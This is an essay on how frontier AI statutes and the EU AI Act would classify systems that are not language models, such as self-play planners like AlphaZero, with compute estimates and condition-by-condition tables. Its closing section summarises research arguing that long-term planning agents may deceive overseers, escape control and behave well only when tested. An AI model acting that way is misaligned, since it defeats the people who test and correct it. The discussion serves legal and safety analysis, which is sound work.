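# How frontier AI laws would classify systems that are not language models

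## What the laws count as a frontier model, and how to test the wording

Frontier AI laws place duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California enacted the first American one, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text. New York and Illinois followed with near-copies, and the European Union covers the same companies in one chapter of its AI Act. Most of the American duties concern disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and keep them secure.

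Frontier AI laws define the models they cover by broad data sets, general output and a count of arithmetic operations. Legislators wrote these definitions when the most capable models were large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and the wording reflects that. The definitions fit language models easily but are a poorer fit for other designs, such as a planner that learns by playing against copies of itself, a robot run by a learned model, a hybrid of a neural network and symbolic reasoning (explicit rules and logic), an agent that keeps learning after release, or a group of small models that work as one system. Classifying any of these systems requires interpreting legal text. A court or regulator could disagree with the result, and on several points competent lawyers would disagree with each other.

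### Models, weights and training compute

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. The state statutes describe a weight similarly, as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine the output for a given input. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model's examples consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a developer may use trillions of them.

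Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. For the standard kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the way forward, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more on the way back, when the software works out the corrections. One worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concerns a real but unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

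6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

The American threshold is 10^26, about 1,300 times as much. A developer would reach it by, for example, training a model with one trillion parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens.

Legislators took an interest in training compute because more of it usually produces a more capable model, but it measures only the number of operations performed. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, yet its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than the model six times its size. In a third example, the developer trained the model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and every pass counts toward the total. A high figure is therefore not evidence that the data were broad. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities"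 and uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

The rule of six suits dense language models, which use every parameter on every token. For other cases, the Commission offers a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. By this method, an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time to train used about 10^23 operations. The method also works for a game player or a robot's controller, which may have no tokens to count, because training them still uses chips.

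The Commission counts compute differently for its two thresholds. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts the compute that directly updates the parameters. For the higher threshold, which concerns systemic risk, it uses a cumulative total that includes the compute a developer uses to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples it discards. This total excludes evaluations, failed experiments, the parent model in distillation (training one model on another's output), and auxiliary models such as value functions, which score how promising a position or action is. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

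The state definition's counting rules are much less detailed. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower examples), reinforcement learning (training through trial, error and reward) or other "material modifications" by the developer. The definition has no rules for synthetic data, discarded samples or auxiliary models.

### The state definition, condition by condition

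The three American statutes share their wording almost to the letter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act ahead of its start date of January 1, 2027, repeats California's definitions. So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, the version that goes from one chamber to the other. Under this state definition a system is a frontier model only if it meets all of these conditions:

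1. It is an AI model, a term that California and New York define very widely.
2. It was "trained on a broad data set".
3. It was "designed for generality of output".
4. It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".
5. Its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

A system that meets the first four is a foundation model. The fifth makes it a frontier model.

The conditions depend on different kinds of facts. Breadth of data depends on how the model was trained. Design for generality depends on the developer's intention, which a lawyer would look for in plans, marketing and architecture. Adaptability depends on what others could later make of the model, whether or not anyone has tried. None of the five conditions concerns dangerous capability, so a harmless model can meet all of them and a dangerous model can fail one.

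A system must meet all five conditions to be covered, so training compute cannot bring it under the law by itself. A model trained with 10^28 operations on a narrow data set is not a foundation model and therefore not a frontier model. The other four conditions matter a good deal for systems that are not language models, though commentary on these laws tends to treat the compute threshold as the test. Those four conditions depend on words that the statutes leave undefined or define loosely. Classifying language models has not required anyone to decide whether a data set is broad because it is large or because it is varied, whether a stream of simulated experience counts as a data set, or how different two tasks must be to count as "distinctive".

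The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's since-rescinded order on AI, and is higher than the 10^25 operations that the EU uses for its strictest tier. The lighter duties apply to a developer once it has begun to train such a model. The heavier duties apply to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

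The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would carry the same wording into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and it is still pending. It copies the three conditions for a foundation model, with two notable changes. First, the model must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce, which ties the law to Congress's constitutional power over trade. Second, the later training that counts towards the threshold includes any other "substantial modification", where the state laws have "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition fits oddly with a compute threshold, because releasing a model's weights takes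 no training compute and so adds nothing to the total.

### The European test

The EU defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. The article also mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which the training targets come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. The words "including where" introduce this phrase, so it is better read as an example than as a requirement. On that reading, a model that was not trained on a data set could still qualify, which is the largest difference between Article 3(63) and the state definition.

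The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but did not change this definition. The amending regulation was published in the Official Journal on July 24 and was due to enter into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as of July 30, shows Article 3(63) with the same wording that the Commission quoted a year earlier. In May 2026, the official page for the guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 version.

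"Significant generality" is no easier to measure than "generality of output", and the Commission concedes that it cannot list the capabilities a model must have, so it gives an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate either language (speech or text, including code) or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, a size that the Act's recitals treat as a sign of generality.

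The Commission justifies its choice of outputs by arguing that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It includes image and video generators on the weaker ground that they can produce a wide range of visual material. This reasoning does not cover a system whose output is a sequence of actions, a set of motor commands or a plan. The Commission's argument makes explicit the assumption, implicit in the state definition, that general ability accompanies language.

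A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it actually performs only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". The guidelines do not bind providers. The Commission uses them to explain how it intends to enforce the Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively.

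Most of the Commission's examples concern models that do not count as general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe. A model trained with the same compute to play chess or video games fails the criterion, provided it cannot generate text, speech, or images and video from text, and it is also too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission treats a weather model the same way. It departs from its own rule when it says that a model that sharpens images meets the criterion because it "can generate images", since the criterion requires images generated from text. A provider with an unusual system should therefore probably not rely too heavily on the exact wording. The guidelines also allow for general-purpose models that fail the criterion, but none of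 the Commission's examples describes one.

The EU rules cover many more models than the American ones. When the guidelines appeared, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For most of those models, the only duties concern documentation and copyright policy. Duties similar to the American ones apply only to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

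A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and safeguards that it has added or plans to add do not help its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. But the presumption and the power to designate apply only to general-purpose models, so a system that does not meet the definition in Article 3(63) cannot be classified as having systemic risk, whatever its compute.

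### What the laws are for

Whether a definition covers the right systems depends on what the law is meant to prevent. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He says definitions should also be precise and workable, so that people can tell without much effort whether the law applies to them. Schuett mainly criticizes the term "artificial intelligence", which he thinks is too vague and too broad to define a law's scope. He recommends that legislators start with the risk they want to reduce, then name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that produce it.

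The frontier laws avoid his main complaint, since they do not try to regulate all of AI. But his standard applies to "foundation model" just as well, and it needs a statement of purpose to work with. The state statutes supply one in their definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or in which property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must involve the model in one of these ways:

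- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude harm from information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also count only harm from a single incident, so a model that caused ten thousand separate small frauds would not meet the threshold, however large the total loss.

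The EU's definition of systemic risk is looser and sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks that can spread at scale through products built on a model and that have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not tie those capabilities to a fixed level, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

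The definitions of catastrophic risk and systemic risk are circular, so they can't be used as written to test whether the laws cover the right systems. Catastrophic risk, in the statutes, means a risk from a frontier model, and systemic risk means a risk from a general-purpose AI model. Under a literal reading, a robot that killed sixty people would pose no catastrophic risk if its controller fell outside the definition of a frontier model, and no definition of the category could ever be too narrow. A useful test has to keep the harms and drop the reference to the category.

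There is good support for attributing this purpose to California's legislators. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature describes its concern as "advanced artificial intelligence systems" that could pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction, with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. That term is broader than "foundation model". New York's findings contain a shorter version of the same passage without the examples. The engrossed Illinois text has no findings, so its purpose has to be inferred from the definition of catastrophic risk alone.

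The findings also show that some gaps in the law are deliberate. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the definitions as a deliberate attempt to reach a select set of developers. The legislature therefore knew that the law could miss a dangerous model because the model or its developer is small, and it accepted that gap for the time being. But the findings record no such choice about architecture. If the law misses a dangerous system because the system learned from simulated games and not from text, that gap appears to be unintended.

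### The test

The same procedure serves for every kind of system.

1. Describe two imagined systems of the same architecture. The harmless version lacks the capabilities that the law is meant to address. The dangerous version has at least one of them, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human oversight.
2. Go through the state definition and the EU test and mark every condition met, not met or disputed.
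3. Work out the legal result. Under the state definition one unmet condition is enough to exclude a system. Under the EU test the indicative criterion gives a provisional answer, which the system's actual generality can overturn.
4. Compare the result with the purpose. If the law covers the harmless version, that is over-inclusion. If it misses the dangerous version, that is under-inclusion.

"Disputed" is for conditions whose meaning a competent lawyer could argue either way from the text. If nobody outside a company knows how much compute it used, the condition is still clear and only the fact is unknown. Since the systems are imagined, the test can stipulate a figure. It is also useful to mark the remaining conditions after a system fails one, because a system that falls short on compute today may pass in two years, and its classification will then depend on the other conditions.

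Frontier AI laws apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and some of the duties begin when training starts. A definition that required proof of danger would apply too late, so the definition has to rely on facts available early, and some harmless models will meet it. California's legislature recognized this. It directed the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. I therefore think over-inclusion should be judged by degree.

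A definition may work well even if it covers a few harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Missing a dangerous system is harder to excuse by the need to rely on early facts, because early facts about that system were also available and the definition used different ones.

### Two controls

The test should give sensible answers on easy systems before we apply it to difficult ones. It should classify a current frontier language model as covered and a weather model as not covered. The California legislature's findings list wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI, so a law that covered forecasting tools would burden uses that the legislature considers beneficial. Suppose the language model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the weather model took 10^24, the figure in the Commission's example.

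| Condition | Language model | Weather model |
|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met |
| State: trained on a broad data set | met | disputed |
| State: designed for generality of output | met | not met |
| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | met | not met |
| State: more than 10^26 operations | met | not met |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **yes** | **no** |
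| EU: more than 10^23 operations | met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | met | not met |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | met | not met |
| **General-purpose AI model?** | **yes** | **no** |
| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **yes** | **no** |

Both laws cover the language model, as they should, since legislators had such models in mind. They cover the dangerous version, which can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and also the harmless version, which has no information about pathogens beyond what a library holds. Including the harmless version is mildly over-inclusive, since the main American consequence is having to publish a set of documents. In the EU, its provider could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but the state definition has no equivalent provision.

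One mark in that column is less certain in practice than it looks in the table, because observers disagree about whether any existing model exceeds 10^26 operations. Brookings, the Washington think tank, says none do, while the law firm Crowell & Moring says a handful do. Epoch AI estimates that some versions of xAI's Grok are above the threshold. Epoch's figures have the advantage of covering particular models, but they are still outside estimates. The dispute has a limited effect on developers' legal duties, because a developer knows its own chip hours and must comply whether or not anyone else can calculate the total. It matters more for enforcement, because a regulator who cannot verify the figure has to take the company's word for it.

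The weather model falls outside both laws, as a harmless version of it should. The only disputed criterion is whether its training data is "broad", a word the statutes do not define. Decades of measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations make a very large data set that is varied within its field, but all of it describes the atmosphere. The model more clearly fails the adaptability criterion, though this would be less clear if its developer could retrain it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and crop yields.

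A dangerous version is harder to imagine. The nearest candidate is an atmospheric model that gives someone expert-level help in releasing a chemical weapon. The statutes exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, so the model would pose the kind of risk the laws address only if it offered something well beyond existing forecasting tools. Even then, neither law would cover the model.

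If the weather model's training compute rose to 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one, it would exceed both thresholds, but its classification would not change. It would not be a foundation model because it is built for one kind of output, and it would not be a general-purpose AI model because it generates no language and performs a narrow set of tasks. That is the right result for a forecasting tool, but the same wording would also exclude any other system built for one kind of output, including one with far more dangerous uses.

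## A planner that learns from self-play

A planner that learns from self-play trains on games it plays against copies of itself. It doesn't need measurements of the atmosphere, as a weather model does, or text that people wrote, as a language model does. The state definition covers only models "trained on a broad data set", so anyone classifying such a planner has to decide whether its games count as a data set.

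### How AlphaZero works

The best-known self-play planner is AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules, without human games or advice on strategy. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before training, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

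AlphaZero improves by repeating four steps:

1. The search program explores possible continuations from the current position, 800 times per move during training. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to promising positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there.
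2. The program counts how often it explored each move and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own proposals because they come from looking ahead.
3. The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules fix the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

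The fourth step minimises this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network predicts the wrong result, and the second grows when its proposals differ from the moves favored by the search. The last term penalizes large parameters, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and later played it in a 100-game match without losing a game. It also discovered on its own the 12 openings most popular among human players. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search to the more promising ones.

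AlphaZero still needed exact rules, which its search program used to work out the position after each move. DeepMind's later system MuZero learns a substitute for them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero converts what it observes, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. It then predicts how that state will change after each action and searches through those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman strength at the three board games and outperformed earlier systems on Atari games. It still has to act in an environment that rewards success, but nobody has to write down how the environment works. The method can therefore be used on many more problems, since few practical problems have exact, known rules.

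### The case for training on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this approach can go far beyond games. They credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality", gained from human writing, expert examples and human preferences. But they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience, by acting and observing the results. Their argument extends one that Sutton made in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argued that the largest advances come from machines that use massive compute and little built-in knowledge.

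Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on what humans already know, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Experience has no such limit, since a better agent can generate better experience. He and Sutton expect the supply of experience to eventually far exceed that of human data. They also expect agents to plan with internal simulations of the world, much as MuZero does, and to keep learning after release.

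Results in games support only part of this case. A game has an undisputed winner and an exact simulator that takes little compute, but a business plan or a drug trial has neither. The essay is a forecast, and Silver has since founded a company whose value depends on that forecast.

That company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in a round led by Sequoia and Lightspeed. It plans to build "superlearners", agents that develop new abilities in simulated environments without human input (City AM, *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). Britain's sovereign AI fund also invested (StartupCafe, *Cea mai mare finanțare seed primită de un startup european*). In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google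 Cloud*). By September it had added six "cofounders", including veterans of Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

Other researchers have left large laboratories to look for alternatives to current language models. One of them, Tim Rocktäschel, has raised $500 million for Recursive Superintelligence, though it is less clear how much his company will rely on self-play. The reporting on Ineffable covers money, staff and chips but does not describe a finished system, so the planner tested here is hypothetical.

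### Two planners

The harmless version is the Go network DeepMind trained in 2017, which can only choose points on a 19-by-19 board or pass.

The dangerous version uses the same method on a much larger scale. Its developer trains one neural network in thousands of simulated environments, including supply chains, factories, markets, and computer networks that it must attack or defend. The planner never sees human text. By the end of training, it can plan an intrusion into a real computer network and carry it out without human oversight, one of the harms listed in the state statutes. Suppose updating its parameters took 2 × 10^24 operations and generating its experience took 160 times as many, the ratio implied by AlphaZero's hardware.

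### Is experience a "broad data set"?

A developer who wanted to stay outside the law would argue that a data set, in ordinary usage, is a collection that somebody has assembled, and that a model "trained on" one learns from material that already existed. AlphaZero had no such material, because its games were generated during training and their content depended on how well the network could play at the time. On this reading, a data set is a source of information outside the model, and a self-play planner has only a set of rules or a simulator. The developer could add that legislators had looser wording available, since the EU definition mentions "a large amount of data" rather than a data set, and only as an example, and that they could have left out the data set condition if they had meant to cover every way of learning.

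A regulator would argue that AlphaZero trained on a data set. The software records each position with the search probabilities and the result, and training draws on these records in batches of 4,096. The records are data in the usual technical sense, so a collection of them is a data set. If DeepMind had saved all 44 million of AlphaZero's chess games and trained a new network on them, that network would clearly have trained on a data set. It would be odd if the original network's status depended on whether anyone kept the files. The statutes do not require humans to have produced the data, and developers of language models already train partly on generated text. The statutes also count reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold, so legislators knew that models learn by trial and error, although they mentioned it as a later stage of work on an existing model.

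The regulator has the better argument about "data set", because the developer's reading makes coverage depend on a detail of storage. But the regulator still has to show that the data set is broad. AlphaZero's chess games all took place on one board under one set of rules, so they are broad only if the word means "large". The dangerous planner's experience comes from thousands of environments and looks broad in the more natural sense of "varied". Counting environments can mislead, though, because ten thousand variations on one warehouse teach roughly one skill. Counting tokens can mislead in the same way when a developer repeats the same text. A regulator would do better to ask what different abilities the environments require. The developer could answer before training starts, because it has to choose or build the environments.

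The regulator's reading could cover systems that only play games. A single network that learned thousands of board games and video games by self-play would also have varied experience. If different games count as "distinctive tasks", it might meet the whole definition once its compute passed 10^26, and its developer would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This would be mildly over-inclusive, as with the harmless language model. The developer's reading would exclude every planner that learned purely from self-play, however dangerous. The purpose of the law favours the regulator's reading, but a court that gave more weight to ordinary usage could reasonably side with the developer, so the condition is disputed.

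There would be no dispute if the developer started from a pretrained language model and added self-play afterwards, because the pretraining text would be a broad data set. The dispute therefore matters most for companies that avoid human data on principle. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed described Silver's career to City AM as an argument for scaling intelligence "without human priors". A company that succeeded at this would have the strongest claim to fall outside the state definition.

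### The algorithm and the network

Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero a general algorithm, with some justification. They used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, adjusting only the random noise that encourages the program to try unusual moves. But they trained a separate network for each game. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, the shogi network among 11,259 and the Go network among 362. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a form of general learning "albeit limited to three games" and notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. It suggests that the network design may contain some element of general learning, but the trained networks do not transfer between games.

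The state definition fits the trained network better than the algorithm. A foundation model must be trained on data, but the AlphaZero algorithm is a procedure for training networks and is not itself trained. A foundation model must also be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". When DeepMind moved from chess to shogi, it reused the algorithm but started again from random parameters, so it did not adapt the chess network. A workable rule would be that a developer is adapting a model if it begins the new task with the old parameters, and making a new one if it starts from random parameters.

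On the other side, California and New York define an AI model so broadly that a lawyer could argue the whole installation is a single model, including the training software, the simulators and the chips. That installation is impressively adaptable, since it can take in the rules of a game and produce a strong player within hours. The argument probably fails, because it would make any laboratory's training cluster a model. The EU definition also weighs against it, because it concerns a model that can itself perform a wide range of tasks, which is different from being able to produce other models.

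Treating each trained network as a separate model is sensible for games, but it leaves a gap. Suppose a company uses one general algorithm to train a hundred narrow planners, each in its own simulator, and one specialises in breaking into computer systems. That planner has narrow data, one purpose and little adaptability, so it falls outside both laws even if it is better at intrusion than any general model. Its compute would not be added to that of the other 99. Together, the planners would give the company general capability in practice, even though none of them is a general-purpose model.

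### Counting the games

The AlphaZero paper reports enough about its hardware for a rough estimate of training compute. DeepMind used 64 second-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to update the network, and 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games. Google's published peak speeds are about 4.5 × 10^13 operations a second for a second-generation chip and 9.2 × 10^13 for a first-generation one. By the European Commission's hardware method, with chips reaching 50 percent of peak speed as in its own worked examples, the 34-hour Go run comes to:

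updates: 64 × 122,400 × (4.5 × 10^13) × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 × 10^20

games: 5,000 × 122,400 × (9.2 × 10^13) × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22

| Training run | Hours | Network updates only | Updates and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^21 |
| Shogi | 12 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Go | 34 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| All three | 55 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

AlphaZero's training compute is below every legal threshold, whether or not the self-play games are counted. With the games included, the Go run would have to be about 3.5 times as large to reach 10^23 operations, 350 times as large to reach 10^25 and 3,500 times as large to reach 10^26. With only the updates counted, it would have to be more than 500 times as large to reach even the lowest threshold. The assumed share of peak speed does not affect this result, because all three runs together would stay just under 10^23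 even if every chip had worked at full speed throughout.

The games took about 160 times as much compute as the updates, mostly because choosing one move takes about 800 forward passes through the network. Learning from the resulting position takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service, gives an even larger ratio for AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate a move and 10^11 to train on it.

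Which thresholds the imagined planner passes depends on whether the operations used to generate its experience are counted. Its updates took 2 × 10^24 operations, which is above 10^23 but below 10^25. Generating its experience took 3.2 × 10^26, enough to pass both the 10^25 threshold and the American one.

#### What the EU guidelines count

Under the European Commission's rule on non-public synthetic data, most of this experience counts toward the 10^25 threshold. It is less clear whether any of it counts toward the 10^23 threshold, which covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase in their proposed rules and conclude that AlphaGo Zero's self-play "unambiguously" counts, because the games depend on the network's current state and would lose much of their value for training a different one. The guidelines do not include that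 explanation and cover generated data only under the cumulative total, which suggests a narrower meaning for the lower threshold. The imagined planner passes 10^23 on its updates alone, so this uncertainty does not affect its classification.

The Commission wrote these rules with language models in mind, and they produce some odd results for self-play:

- Because only non-public synthetic data counts, a developer could try to remove the largest part of its total by publishing its games. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which is hardly true of games that a developer generated itself, but the text contains no exception for them.
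- The rule on generated data refers to forward passes, which are the work of a neural network. A detailed simulation of a factory may need a great deal of ordinary computation as well. The Commission's general rule, which counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, would include the simulator, but the specific rule does not mention it.
- The exclusion for auxiliary models, which names value functions, applies even when the auxiliary model is the same as the main one. AlphaZero's network is partly a value function. The better view is that a network the developer releases and uses to choose actions is not auxiliary, but a provider could argue for a discount.
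- The AI Act measures compute in floating-point operations. The first-generation TPUs that played AlphaZero's games used integer arithmetic, so a literal reader could leave out nearly the whole total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation compiles its database of models, says that it reports integer operations for older models where those were the relevant ones. The state definition avoids the problem by naming both kinds.

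#### What "trained using" covers

The state definition has no rule on generated data, so the answer depends on what it means for a model to be "trained using" a quantity of computing power. A developer could say that training means adjusting parameters and that generating games is preparing data. Nobody counts the electricity novelists used to write the books in a language model's data set, so the developer could argue that its own data preparation shouldn't count either.

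The comparison is weak because a language model's developer can obtain books without using computing power to write them, whereas AlphaZero could not have trained without playing. The games and the updates were parts of one process, run by the same developer at the same time, and each depended on the other. The statutes also include reinforcement learning in the total, and since reinforcement learning consists of acting and then learning from the result, it would be strange to count only the learning. The games therefore probably count. But the developer has a real textual argument against counting them, and no rule on generated data settles the question, so this condition is disputed as well.

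### How the two planners are classified

| Condition | Go player | General planner |
|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met |
| State: trained on a broad data set | disputed | disputed |
| State: designed for generality of output | not met | disputed |
| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | not met | met |
| State: more than 10^26 operations | not met | disputed |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **no** | **disputed** |
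| EU: more than 10^23 operations | not met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | not met | disputed |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | not met | met |
| **General-purpose AI model?** | **no** | **yes, probably** |
| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **no** | **yes, probably** |

Both laws correctly exclude the Go player, and training it with more compute would not change that. The chess model in the European Commission's examples was trained with about 35 times as much compute as the Go player and is still too narrow to qualify.

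The planner produces only actions, but a sequence of actions can be a delivery schedule, a factory design or a cyberattack. Its output is therefore general in its effects, even though a developer could describe it as a single kind of output, like a forecast. There is also a reasonable case that the planner generates language in the Commission's sense, which includes code. It generates text if it attacks a computer by typing commands one character at a time, but arguably not if it picks the same commands from a numbered menu. The attack would be identical, and a developer could switch between the two designs fairly easily.

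The EU test does not depend on this point. The planner is assumed to have significant generality and to perform a wide range of tasks, so it would qualify under the Commission's exception even if it failed the indicative criterion.

The state definition is less certain to cover the planner, because the regulator would have to win all three arguments, on the data set, the output and the compute. If each were an even bet and independent of the others, the chance of coverage would be one in eight. The real chance is higher, since a judge who reads one condition in light of the law's purpose will probably read the others that way too.

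### Regulating long-term planning agents as a class

All three disputes arise because the state definition describes how a model was made and what it produces. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) instead proposes regulating a type of agent called a long-term planning agent. Such an agent chooses its actions for their effect on a goal over a long period.

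Cohen and his colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a distant goal will usually do better if nobody can interrupt it or change the goal. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance. This applies to any long-term planner, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning. Tests are unlikely to reveal the tendency, since an agent that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well during it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published by CHAI, the University of California, Berkeley centre where Cohen works, sums up the concern as one about systems "that cannot be safely tested".

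Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", or long-term planning agents. They would also strictly control the resources needed to build one and, according to their abstract, make reporting mandatory.

Under this approach, a regulator could classify the imagined planner without deciding whether experience is a data set or whether actions are a general output. The approach would also cover a narrow planner trained only for intrusion, if the planner worked toward a distant goal and was capable enough.

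The words "sufficiently capable" are hard to apply. AlphaZero also plans toward a result at the end of a long game, so a ban would exclude it only because its abilities are harmless. The proposal has to apply before a developer builds an agent, when nobody can test what it can do. The regulator would therefore need to estimate capability from the resources the developer plans to use, most obviously compute. It would then have to decide whether the compute used for self-play games counts, which the state definition leaves open.

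"Long-term" is also hard to define. A planner may look ahead by a hundred moves, a week or a year, and no horizon separates safe agents from dangerous ones. The MuZero paper points out that planning programs already help with logistics and chemical synthesis, and a loose definition could cover their more capable successors. An overly broad definition would matter much more here than in the state laws, which mostly require developers to publish documents, because the developer of a covered system would lose the right to build it.

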